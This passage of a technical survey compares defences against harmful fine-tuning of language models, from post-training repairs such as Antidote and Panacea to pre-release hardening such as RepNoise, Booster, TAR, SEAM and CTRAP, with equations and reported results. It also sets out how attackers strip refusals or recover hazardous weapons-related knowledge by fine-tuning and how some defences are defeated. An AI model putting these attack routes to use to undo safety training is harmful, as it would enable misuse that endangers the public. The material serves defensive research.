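On film reviews with Llama-2-7B, this lowered the share of harmful answers by at most 17.8 percentage points, from 79.0% to 61.2%, so most answers were still harmful. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by at most 1.83 points, but that figure also comes from film reviews. On mathematics, accuracy fell from 21.9% to 16.1%. Deleting more weights makes the model safer but less accurate. Raising the share of deleted weights from 10% to 25% reduced harmful answers on film reviews from 64.6% to 57.0% and accuracy from 93.4% to 80.1%.

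Antidote probably does not find harmful weights specifically. If it depended on finding them, choosing the weights using harmless data should have worked much worse. But when Huang and colleagues tried this, the share of harmful answers rose only from 67.4% to 68.5%. The weights it selects probably matter for answers of every kind, which would also explain the loss in mathematics.

However, about 1,000 harmful examples are enough for the method, and scoring and deleting the weights took only two to three minutes (0.04 hours).

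### Panacea: moving the weights to raise harmful loss

Wang, Huang and colleagues began with an even cruder repair. They added random noise to the tuned weights, and the model gave fewer harmful answers. But with enough noise, its accuracy in mathematics fell below 1%. Panacea looks for a change of limited size that raises the harmful loss as much as possible:

ε = ρ∇L_harm(θ)/‖∇L_harm(θ)‖

Here L_harm is the loss on the provider's own set of harmful answers, and ρ sets the size of the change. Suppose harmful training has moved w to 0.9 in the earlier one-weight model. The harmful loss rises fastest in the direction away from 1, so with ρ = 0.5 the repair moves w back to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5 at which we count the model as harmful.

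Panacea recomputes ε at every training step and trains the model to minimise

L_task(θ) − λ(L_harm(θ + ε) − L_harm(θ))

The second term rewards weights at which adding ε would raise the harmful loss a lot. When training ends, the provider adds the final ε to the weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues class Panacea as a defence applied after fine-tuning, but the second term changes the loss throughout fine-tuning, so only a party that controls the loss can use Panacea as designed. Each step also needs three gradients instead of one.

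When Llama-2-7B learned mathematics from data that was 0% to 20% harmful, Panacea lowered the average share of harmful answers from 40.3% to 19.1%, with no loss of accuracy. Nearly all the benefit came from adding ε at the end. With 10% harmful data, the share was 44.3% before that step and 20.1% after it. The improvement was much smaller on news classification, from 54.3% to 44.5%. Panacea was also less reliable when the attack used harmful data from a different source. It lowered the share from 74.6% to 11.7% when 5% of the data was harmful, but only from 84.8% to 41.7% when 10% was.

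The table gives the results from Wang, Huang and colleagues' test on three chat models, averaged over the models.

| | What the provider needs | Extra work | Harmful answers | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Nothing | None | 43.5% | 54.7% |
| Safe LoRA | Base and chat weights | Seconds after training | 44.5% | 54.8% |
| Antidote | Harmful questions and answers | Minutes after training | 30.5% | 52.2% |
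| Panacea | Harmful questions and answers, control of the loss | Two more gradients per step | 23.7% | 54.5% |

Panacea's own designers ran this comparison, and the only method that did better than Antidote is the one that needs control of the loss.

### Repair compared with control of the loss

Repair's main advantage is that it depends less on how the customer trained the model. Huang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on mathematics for different numbers of epochs. Between one epoch and 40, the share of harmful answers rose from 55.4% to 75.0% with Lisa, which alternates safety and task training, but only from 61.5% to 63.6% with Antidote. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this to Antidote's removing harmful weights after the damage instead of trying to control training. Antidote is still affected by the learning rate,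 and its share of harmful answers rose from 53.5% to 68.8% as the rate went from very low to very high.

Repairs that assume the damage is in a particular place can be highly sensitive to how the model was fine-tuned. Lee and colleagues split each weight update into directions and removed the two that contributed most. This restored refusals in four models after short harmful fine-tuning runs that changed only the attention layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, and an attacker who knew about it could defeat it by spreading the damage over more directions. A detector meant to warn of such failures missed most of them.

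Seth and colleagues describe the general trade-off: the more precisely a repair targets part of the model, the more it depends on having correctly identified which parts are responsible for safety. Adding a safety term to the loss doesn't require identifying those parts, but it does depend on which examples the provider chose, as does a repair based on harmful examples.

A provider can also leave the tuned weights unchanged and add protection when the model runs. *HyperSafe* (2026) does this with a small extra network, 3–4% of the model's size. Fine-tuning had raised the average share of harmful answers to 19–31%, and HyperSafe lowered it to below 1% while keeping task accuracy within one point. Repair and added protection are probably the best options for a company whose customers write their own loss functions, as long as the tuned model stays on the company's servers.

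### People who hold the weights

None of these methods constrains a person who has downloaded the weights. That person can fine-tune on data no provider has filtered, and need not run Safe LoRA or Antidote, train with Panacea's loss or keep HyperSafe's extra network attached.

Repairing a model before handing it over doesn't prevent further training either. In the one-weight example, Panacea moved w back to 0.4, but two more steps on the harmful loss at a learning rate of 0.1 would take it past 0.5 again. Knowing where refusals are stored can also help an attacker. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) repairs a tuned model by copying the original model's refusal direction into its weights. The paper builds on earlier work that removed refusals by deleting that direction, without any training.

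Repair is more useful to honest developers who accidentally weaken a downloaded model's refusals by fine-tuning it on medical or legal text. Seth and colleagues note that these developers are usually in the best position to measure the damage and repair it. They have both the original and the fine-tuned weights, so they can use Safe LoRA if the base model is also public.

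## Hardening weights before release

A developer who publishes weights has full control of the loss function until the day of release and none afterwards. Most offline defences use that control to look for weights from which harmful training makes little progress. Zloczower and colleagues call this strategy anchoring, and twelve of the fifteen defences they survey rely mainly on it. (The other three let harmful training proceed but try to make the model's general ability collapse with it.)

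The developer has to prepare for an attacker it will never observe, so its training objective needs some stand-in for the attacker. Anchoring methods use three kinds: a change of limited size to the model, a store of information that harmful training would draw on, or a simulated attack. All three add something to an ordinary safety-training loss

L_align = L_safe + L_cap

where L_safe is the safety loss and L_cap the capability loss. L_harm below is the harmful loss.

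### Refusals that survive a bounded change

If nobody knows how an attacker will change the model, the developer can train against the worst change up to a certain size:

minimise over θ: max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_cap(θ)

Δ is the set of changes the model should withstand. They can apply to the weights, as written here, or to the activations.

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) focuses on activations. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on film reviews mixed with harmful examples, then compared its attention-layer outputs on the original refusal examples before and after fine-tuning. As the share of harmful examples rose, the outputs changed more and the model gave more harmful answers. They conjecture that this drift in activations breaks the refusals. The measurements are consistent with that but don't establish it, because harmful training could separately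 change the activations and weaken the refusals.

The link between weights and activations is simple. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning adds ΔW to the matrix, the output changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. The next layer receives the old output plus an unwanted addition, ε = ΔWx. Vaccine's designers don't know what ΔW will be, so at each training step they compute the ε that would most increase the refusal loss. For layer l, a first-order approximation gives

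ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖g‖

where g_l is the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to that layer's output, g is the gradients of all layers joined together, and ρ limits the total size of the addition. With a single layer, a gradient of (3, 4) and ρ = 2, the addition is (1.2, 1.6). Vaccine then runs the model again with ε added and updates the weights to lower the refusal loss under those conditions. This takes two passes through the model per step instead of one.

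In their own tests, Huang and colleagues found that Vaccine lowered the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning by up to 9.8 percentage points compared with ordinary safety training. It also lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning task by up to 1.8 points. They designed Vaccine for providers that fine-tune models on customers' data, but publishers of weights can use it too.

Two later methods perturb different parts of the model. T-Vaccine perturbs only the layers it selects by the size of their harmful gradients, which saves enough memory to run on a consumer graphics card. VAA perturbs the weights instead of the activations. It also divides the safety examples into groups and emphasizes whichever group the model currently handles worse, so a low average refusal loss is less likely to mask a few bad failures. A related method, SAM-unlearning, applies bounded weight changes while training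 a model to forget hazardous knowledge.

LoX, which Perin, Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, involves no further training. It takes the change ΔW that safety training made to a weight matrix, finds the few directions that account for most of it, and moves the weights further along them:

W_released = W + α(ΔW)_k

Here W already includes the safety training, (ΔW)_k is the part of the change along its k main directions, and α sets how far to extrapolate. In the earlier model with one weight, this would resemble continuing from −1 to −3. An attacker with a learning rate of 0.1 would then need 20 steps instead of 14, a modest gain for tripling the distance from zero. Zloczower and colleagues intend LoX to help more in real models by moving the weights into a flatter region, where the same harmful updates have less effect.

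In all these methods, the developer has to choose the size of the change, and an attacker who trains for long enough can exceed it. A larger ρ covers more attacks but makes training harder, because the model has to keep refusing despite greater interference with its internal computation.

### Removing what harmful training would use

A second family assumes that refusal training mostly hides harmful abilities. Internally, the model still represents harmful text in a form it could use to write more, and fine-tuning only has to reconnect that to the output. If so, the developer should remove the underlying information. The general loss is

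L_align − βL_harm + αR_purge

The minus sign makes training raise the harmful loss, and R_purge penalises useful structure in the model's activations on harmful text.

The main example is RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) present in *Representation Noising*. They start from a theoretical model in which the probability that training moves from one set of weights to another depends on the gap in harmful loss between the starting weights and the attacker's goal, and on the gradients along the way. Using a simplified version of this model, they argue that the best starting weights are those whose activations carry as little information as possible about harmful inputs.

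RepNoise's loss has three parts:

L_RepNoise = L_cap + αL_noise − βL_harm

Raising the harmful loss on its own can damage the model's general language ability, so the objective includes a capability term. It can also leave the earlier layers representing harmful text in detail after the last layers have lost the ability to produce it, and a little training will then restore the model's ability to write it. The noise term, L_noise, therefore measures, layer by layer, how far the activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise.

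In theory, the distance between the activations and noise is a KL divergence, but in practice RepNoise uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a sample of each and doesn't need a formula for either distribution. This substitution may weaken the guarantee. If the activations for every harmful text followed the same noise distribution, they would reveal nothing about which text produced them. But activations can look like noise overall and still depend on the text, just as encrypted messages look random and still carry their contents.

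In the designers' main test, the attacker trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, at three learning rates. The table shows the average score from a harmfulness classifier (higher is worse) for the weakest and strongest of these attacks.

| | Before the attack | 1,000 examples, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, learning rate 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
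| No defence | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Further refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 1) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Refusal training on 10,000 more prompts gave no protection, which supports the view that refusals hide the harmful ability without removing it. The row without the noise term shows that this term provides most of RepNoise's protection. Security Vectors is an online defence whose user trains an adapter on harmful data beforehand and keeps it attached and frozen during fine-tuning. RepNoise did better than Security Vectors against the stronger attack, which is unusual because RepNoise is an offline defence and doesn't control the training run.

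RepNoise also kept toxicity low on a second task, in which the attacker trained the model for four epochs on 351 examples to continue toxic text. Average toxicity reached 0.40 to 0.74 without a defence and at most 0.07 with RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues report that the model kept its general capability and could still learn harmless tasks through fine-tuning.

They claim generalisation only to kinds of harm drawn from the same distribution as the defender's examples. In their main test, the defender and the attacker both used the BeaverTails dataset, but a real attacker could choose data unlike the defender's. KT-IPA, a 2025 method, purges activations in a similar way but also trains against simulated attacks, so it partly belongs to the next family of methods.

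### Simulating one harmful step

Developers can also run the attack themselves during safety training and adjust the weights according to what happens. The loss becomes

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack on θ

and R penalises whatever the developer doesn't want to find at θ′.

Booster simulates the shortest possible attack, a single step. Writing g for the gradient of the harmful loss at θ, Huang's group minimise

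L_safe(θ) + λ[L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − αg/‖g‖)]

The bracketed term is how much one harmful step of length α lowers the harmful loss. For a short step, this is roughly α‖g‖, so Booster in effect trains the model to have a small harmful gradient. In the one-weight model, at a weight of −1, the harmful loss is 2 and its slope has size 2. A step of length 0.1 lowers the loss to 1.805, a fall of 0.195, which is close to α‖g‖ = 0.2.

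An exact gradient of the bracketed term would require second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of compute for a large model. Booster leaves them out and uses the difference between the gradients on harmful data before and after the step. Each update then needs three gradients, one on refusals and two on harmful data.

Harmful loss can be flat without being high. Huang's group tracked it during later fine-tuning and found that Booster's model started with a lower harmful loss than the ordinary safety-trained model. But Booster's loss fell much more slowly, and after 2,000 steps it was well above the ordinary model's.

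In its main tests, Booster mixed harmful examples into film reviews and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mixture with LoRA for 20 epochs. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful after fine-tuning. The only online defence in the table is Lisa, which alternates between safety and task training.

| | 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 2,500 examples, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
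| Ordinary safety training | 21.9% | 61.7% | 75.3% |
| RepNoise | 20.7% | 55.5% | 73.1% |
| Vaccine | 12.1% | 55.2% | 73.8% |
| Lisa | 14.5% | 39.1% | 51.5% |
| Booster | 4.8% | 25.5% | 50.9% |

Huang's group, which designed Booster, ran all of these tests, including those of RepNoise, which did far worse than in its original tests. The group suggests that harmful fine-tuning can sometimes reshape the activations that RepNoise had turned into noise. The two sets of tests also differ in too many ways to say which result is more typical.

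The last column is the most relevant to a publisher. With 500 examples, Vaccine reduced harmful answers from 13.6% to 4.5%, and Booster reduced them to 3.8%. With 2,500, Vaccine made almost no difference, and the model with Booster gave harmful answers about half the time. The longer runs had five times as many steps and five times as many harmful examples, so they don't separate the effects of the two, but an attacker can increase both. Huang's group call the increase in harmful answers with the harmful ratio a common weakness of alignment-stage defences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* likewise suggests that such defences may share a limit against attackers who adapt.

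Results varied by task and model too. Booster lowered the share of harmful answers from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B and from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B. It lowered the share only from 40.7% to 36.7% when Llama was fine-tuned on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions. Task accuracy equaled or slightly exceeded that of ordinary safety training. The main tests did not measure general ability outside the customer's task.

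Booster works only within a fairly narrow range of settings. The share of harmful answers stayed below 9% with λ between 5 and 20, but it was 26.0% at λ = 1 and 77.2% at λ = 100. Raising the length of the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share from 8.3% to 72.4%. Booster needs very little harmful data. Fifty examples worked about as well as 5,000, though 20 were too few. It increased safety training time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours.

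All the main tests fine-tuned with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. A provider can cap the learning rate at this value, but an attacker who holds the weights can often compensate for a flatter loss by raising the rate.

### TAR's inner and outer loops

Simulating one fine-tuning step gives a developer little information about what happens after hundreds. In 2023, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), which simulates several. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted task, then changes the original so that a copy fine-tuned the same way would still have a high loss on that task. They designed MLAC to stop BERT-style models, an older kind that reads text but doesn't write it, from learning to classify text by gender.

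Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed this idea into TAR (tampering attack resistance) for modern language models. They used it to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model and to preserve its refusals. During training, an inner loop simulates the attacker and an outer loop acts as the defender.

1. The inner loop picks an attack from a prepared set, copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy for up to 64 steps, with the attacker's ordinary cross-entropy loss.
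2. At several points along this run, TAR computes a tamper-resistance loss L_TR on examples kept out of the attack data. This loss is high when the attack is succeeding. The average of its gradients is g_TR.
3. TAR discards the attacked copy and returns to θ. There it computes g_retain, the gradient of a loss that protects the model's ordinary abilities.
4. The outer loop makes one update, θ ← θ − η(λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain), and the next round starts from the new weights.

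Only the outer update survives. The simulated attacks exist to provide information about how θ should move. The retain loss in step 3 is

L_retain = L_LM(θ) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

where L_LM is the usual prediction loss on harmless text x, h is the model's internal activations and θ₀ is the weights before tamper-resistance training began. Tamirisa and colleagues found that holding these activations in place helped to preserve general ability.

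Step 2 approximates how a change in θ would affect the loss after the attack, since g_TR only describes the effect of changing the attacked weights. An exact calculation would require differentiating through all 64 training steps. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed amount to θ, so that any change to θ changes the attacked weights by the same amount.

In the one-weight model, the approximation gets the direction right but greatly overstates the defender's influence on the outcome. Each harmful step at a learning rate of 0.1 removes 10% of the distance to w = 1, so if the defender moves the starting point by 0.1, the endpoint moves by 0.035 after 10 steps and by about 0.0001 after 64. The approximation gives 0.1 in both cases. Real loss surfaces are much more complicated, so whether the approximation is good enough has to be tested by experiment.

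Simulating a separate attack for every length from 1 to 64 steps would be very slow, so TAR runs one 64-step attack and treats each point along it as the end of a shorter attack. Even so, training an eight-billion-weight model took eight high-end processors with 80 GB of memory each, and Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation needed to scale up as a limitation.

### An entropy loss for hazardous knowledge

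The obvious choice for L_TR is minus the attacker's loss, as in MLAC, but this delayed the attacker only briefly when Tamirisa and colleagues tried it. The model learned a shortcut in which its cross-entropy became enormous for the first few steps of each attack and then dropped.

For knowledge, they instead maximise entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens:

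L_TR = Σ p(t) log p(t), summed over all tokens t and computed at the attacked weights

The entropy loss is the negative of the entropy, so minimizing it maximizes the entropy. Suppose there are only four tokens. A model that gives 0.97 to one wrong token and 0.01 to each of the others has a cross-entropy of 4.6 on the right one, which is good for a defender who wants the attacker's loss to be high, but its entropy is only 0.17. The highest possible entropy is 1.39, reached when every token gets 0.25, and the cross-entropy is then also 1.39 whichever token is right. Minimizing the entropy loss therefore pushes the model toward a uniform distribution, while maximizing cross-entropy pushes it toward being confidently wrong. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is 11.76.

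Before the two loops start, TAR applies an initial safeguard, similar to RepNoise, that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, a different one for each token. On its own, this safeguard lowered accuracy on hazardous biology to 27.3% before any attack, but attacks raised the average back to 61.6%, so TAR's resistance to attacks comes from the loops.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the defence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using WMDP, a set of four-option questions that stand in for expert knowledge relevant to weapons. Guessing would score 25%. They ran 26 attacks on the biology version of the defence and 24 on each of the other two, varying the data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Most attacks lasted 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated attacks used in training. The table shows the results they reported, including those for RMU, an earlier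 method for removing knowledge that doesn't train against simulated attacks.

| Hazardous subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | RMU, average after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
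| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Biology is the strictest test because the undefended model scored highest there, and TAR's protection in that subject is substantial. But across the three subjects, TAR reduced accuracy on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and few developers would publish a model that had lost so much. A weaker setting of λ_TR gave a better trade-off in biology, with accuracy of 62.5% on general knowledge and 39.9% on hazardous knowledge after attacks.

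TAR's designers also adapted MLAC to language models. The adapted version scored 50.6% in biology after the attack and had lost even more general knowledge than TAR, with 49.1% remaining. This result is weak evidence of how well MLAC works on the task Henderson and colleagues designed it for.

TAR's protection depends closely on the attacks simulated in its inner loop. An early version did badly against attacks that combined harmless and hazardous training data, with an average post-attack score of 58.7%. When the designers added a similar attack to the simulations, that score fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, which is true only of weaknesses they find before release. Resistance also remained uneven against LoRA and against some learning rates that the simulations had not covered.

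Raising the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 also made the plateau in the attacker's loss higher and longer. In one 1,000-step attack on the biology version, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, whereas a comparison method lost its protection in under 20 steps. But other researchers pointed out that the result at 1,000 steps changed with the order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to a software fault that had reused the same orders in training and testing. After correcting it, they found that the plateau was consistent for 500 steps in nearly all attacks and variable after that. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues obtained their 66-step recovery with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which lies between the rates in the designers' tests, although they used a slightly newer Llama.

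The results for honest users are mixed. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology version on economics, its accuracy on that subject rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, and little hazardous knowledge returned. However, attacks that failed to recover the hazardous knowledge also tended to leave the model with poor general ability. The team considers this the attacker's problem, but warns that someone whose otherwise innocent dataset contains a few hazardous texts could also end up with a bad model.

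### A preference loss for refusals

Maximum entropy is no use for refusals, because a model should respond to a harmful request with a clear refusal and not with random tokens. Here TAR uses the DPO loss, which compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. Let r be a refusal, y a harmful answer to the same prompt x, θ′ the weights after the simulated attack and p₀ the probabilities from the original model. Then

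L_TR = −log σ(β[log(p(r | x; θ′)/p₀(r | x)) − log(p(y | x; θ′)/p₀(y | x))])

where σ is the same function as in the token-wise loss. Suppose β is 0.1 and a simulated attack lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 3 and raises that of the harmful answer by 5. The difference in brackets is −8 and the loss is 1.17. If the refusal had instead gained 4 and the harmful answer lost 4, the loss would be 0.37. The outer loop looks for starting weights that make the second outcome more likely, even though every step of the inner loop pushes towards the first.

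TAR applies its refusal term in the outer loop, which the developer runs before release. It resembles an online defence in that it uses a refusal term and harmful training at the same time, but the real attacker's loss contains no such term. TAR can therefore influence the real attack only through the starting weights, and only to the extent that the attack resembles the ones it simulated.

In Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments, the defense held up better against simulated attacks than real ones. By the end of 100 outer rounds, the model preferred the refusal to the harmful answer almost every time, throughout the simulated attacks. They then ran five real attacks, each with ten epochs (170 to 340 steps) on 541 harmful conversations from a different dataset. The average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

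The gain of less than nine points came with large drawbacks. The model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation from 1 to 10, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Even before any tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 31.4% of the time, up from 14.7%. TAR's designers say jailbreak resistance was not a priority for them and suggest combining TAR with a stronger defence against jailbreaks. It should be a priority for a publisher, because far more people will try a prompt than will run a fine-tuning job. This version would not count as immunised under the stability condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*.

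TAR protected refusals much less well than it kept knowledge out, probably for two reasons. First, the entropy loss flattens the attacker's loss at a high value, but Tamirisa and colleagues note that the preference loss doesn't necessarily do so. A preference for a refusal over one particular harmful answer also doesn't rule out that the model will write a different one. Second, the refusal version leaves the model's knowledge in place, so the attacker only has to make the model willing to use it.

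### Training against generated patches

TAR's inner loop is slow because it runs real fine-tuning. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces it with a hypernetwork, a second network that generates the attack directly. The hypernetwork takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt as input and outputs a pair of small matrices for each layer it attacks. The product of each pair is a LoRA patch like one an attacker might obtain by training. Generating a patch takes a single pass, and because the hypernetwork is differentiable, gradients can flow through the whole process without TAR's approximation.

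The two networks take turns. While the defended model stays fixed, the hypernetwork learns to generate patches that raise

log σ(log p(y | x) − log p(r | x))

with the patch applied, so that the patched model prefers the harmful answer y to the refusal r. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed and the defended model learns to prefer the refusal despite the patch. In the same phase, AntiDote removes the patch and trains the clean model on ordinary tasks, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model's predictions. Separating the two is supposed to stop the attack from distorting what the model learns about being useful. Since the hypernetwork trains again after every change to the defence, the model also doesn't end up adapted to one fixed set of attacks.

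Sanyal and colleagues applied AntiDote to ten models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on data that was 20% harmful. The models with AntiDote gave harmful answers to between 5.1% and 9.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 31.5% to 44.2% after ordinary safety training. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task was at least as good on nearly every model, and the researchers report a drop of less than 0.5% on general benchmarks.

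In the same tests, Booster's rate of harmful answers ranged from 8.1% to 13.5%, so this simpler method achieved most of AntiDote's improvement over ordinary safety training. Booster did slightly better than AntiDote on one model, Aya Expanse 8B. When the fine-tuning task was mathematics, it allowed 6.5% harmful answers, compared with AntiDote's 8.8%. TAR's range was 24.1% to 33.0%, and RepNoise's was 30.8% to 43.5%, barely different from no special defence.

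Sanyal and colleagues describe an adversary with unrestricted access to the weights and no fixed budget. Their main fine-tuning test is much milder, since four fifths of the data was harmless, and it resembles a careless customer fine-tuning a model through a provider. An adversary who wanted an unrestricted model would leave out the harmless data and train a patch on whatever harmful data they chose, for as long as it took. The defence has prepared the model only for patches that the hypernetwork learned to generate.

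## Making a tampered model useless

The second offline strategy, self-destruction, lets harmful loss fall but tries to make capability loss rise with it. If this works, the attacker gets a model that no longer refuses harmful requests but can do little. The name comes from the 2023 paper that introduced MLAC, although MLAC tries to keep harmful loss high. Zloczower and colleagues classify the later methods SEAM, CTRAP and SDD under this strategy.

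Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *CTRAP* why a developer might prefer making a tampered model useless over anchoring. They applied two anchoring methods, one of them RepNoise, to Llama-2-7B and then trained the model on 500 harmful examples. The harmful loss started higher than in an undefended model, but the difference disappeared after about 400 steps. Yi and colleagues argue that both methods leave the model's general ability to learn intact, so it can relearn whatever was removed. They therefore want harmful training to destroy that ability.

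### Opposing gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, link harmful training to capability through the gradients. Their method, SEAM, relies on the fact that a small step of harmful training at learning rate α changes the capability loss by about

−α(∇L_harm · ∇L_cap)

If the dot product is negative, the step raises the capability loss. SEAM therefore trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions. With the default weights, its loss is

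L_SEAM = −log L_harm + L_safe + 0.01 cos(∇L_harm, ∇L_cap)

The first term raises the harmful loss, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The second is a refusal loss, without which the model's general ability was close to chance before any attack. The last is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which training pushes towards −1.

Adding a second weight, v, to the earlier one-weight model shows the effect. The harmful loss is still ½(w − 1)², and the developer publishes the model at w = −1 and v = 0. If an ordinary model has a capability loss of ½(v − 1)², that loss stays at 0.5 because harmful training moves only w. If a defence has changed the capability loss to ½(w − v + 2)², the loss is still 0.5 at release, but its gradient there is (1, −1), while the harmful gradient is (−2, 0). The two gradients have a dot product of −2 and a cosine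 similarity of −0.71. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first harmful step moves w to −0.8 and raises the capability loss to 0.72. After 14 steps, w has passed the harmful threshold of 0.5, and the capability loss is 3.2.

Like Booster, SEAM avoids computing second derivatives. It estimates their effect from how much each gradient changes when the weights move a tiny distance. Even so, the term roughly triples the training time.

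Wang and colleagues applied SEAM to the chat version of Llama-2-7B and trained the resulting model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is the average score from a classifier, and capability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. The SEAM model's capability was 50.8% before the attacks.

| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, capability | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, capability |
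|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

At the lower learning rates, the model mostly keeps refusing and loses only some of its ability. At 10⁻⁴ and above, it breaks down and replies with strings of words such as "to", "the" and "you". The cosine term causes this breakdown. When Wang and colleagues cut the term's weight to a hundredth of the default, the attack at 10⁻⁴ produced a model with a harmfulness of 67.5% and a capability of 47.3%.

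The SEAM paper counts an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while capability stays above 30%. None of the attacks in its main tests on Llama-2 met this standard, but some in its additional tests did. At one learning rate, Llama-3.2-3B ended with a harmfulness of 17.5% and a capability of 40.4%. At another, Llama-3.1-8B ended at 12.6% and 35.5%. Both were still far less harmful than the undefended models, which reached 77% to 78%. SEAM also reduced capability more on Llama-3.1-8B, from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack.

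### A simulated step towards collapse

CTRAP, short for collapse trap, simulates one step of harmful training, as Booster does. Booster tries to make that step ineffective, whereas CTRAP tries to make it ruinous. The target is a model that answers everything with the same word, such as "error". The collapse loss measures how far the model is from that state:

L_collapse(θ) = the average of −log p("error" | preceding text ; θ) over ordinary dialogue

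CTRAP minimises

L_align(θ) + λL_collapse(θ − α∇L_harm(θ))

so that the model works normally at θ but moves towards collapse after a harmful step. For a short step, the collapse loss after the step is roughly L_collapse(θ) − α(∇L_harm · ∇L_collapse). The first part has to stay high, or the published model would itself be broken. Training therefore has to work mainly on the dot product, making the direction that lowers harmful loss also lead towards collapse. In this respect CTRAP is close to SEAM, though it specifies what the broken model should do.

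When Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 7.1% of test prompts after ordinary safety training and 2.7% with CTRAP. With 500 examples, the rates were 65.5% and 11.3%, while Booster offered no protection, at 66.9%. CTRAP lowered the average rate from 25.1% to 4.0% across three models and both purely harmful and mixed data.

These attacks were mild compared with those open-weight models can face. The paper is about fine-tuning services, and its attackers used LoRA, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and at most 500 harmful examples. The defence also depends on well-chosen settings. In one test with 100 harmful examples, the rate was 2.2% with a simulated step size of 0.1, but 12.2% at 0.01 and 10.5% at 1.

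The main tests count harmful answers but do not measure general ability after an attack, so they cannot distinguish a collapsed model from one that still refuses. Some direct evidence shows collapse, including a sample reply that soon turns into "error" repeated. A plot of the collapse loss is harder to interpret because Yi and colleagues describe the loss as rising when the trap takes effect, but by their definition a collapsing model has a low collapse loss.

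### Good answers to the wrong questions

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, change only the training data. (SDD stands for self-degraded defence.) They paired about 8,000 harmful prompts with well-written answers to other questions, replacing any answer that happened to be relevant. A question about how to kill someone might get instructions for making coffee. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy:

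L_SDD(θ) = the average of −log p(unrelated answer | harmful prompt ; θ)

The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning makes a harmful answer more likely and the model's original answer less likely. Most chat models would originally have refused, but an SDD model would have produced a good piece of general writing, so suppressing that answer should damage its ability to write good answers at all.

This last step is the weak one because the probabilities depend on the prompt. A model could learn to stop giving coffee instructions in response to questions about killing and still give them to someone who wants to make coffee. Chen and colleagues offer a theorem in support, but it treats a language model as a linear classifier over selected features. The theorem proves that general ability falls for some values of the model's parameters, but not that SDD training produces those values.

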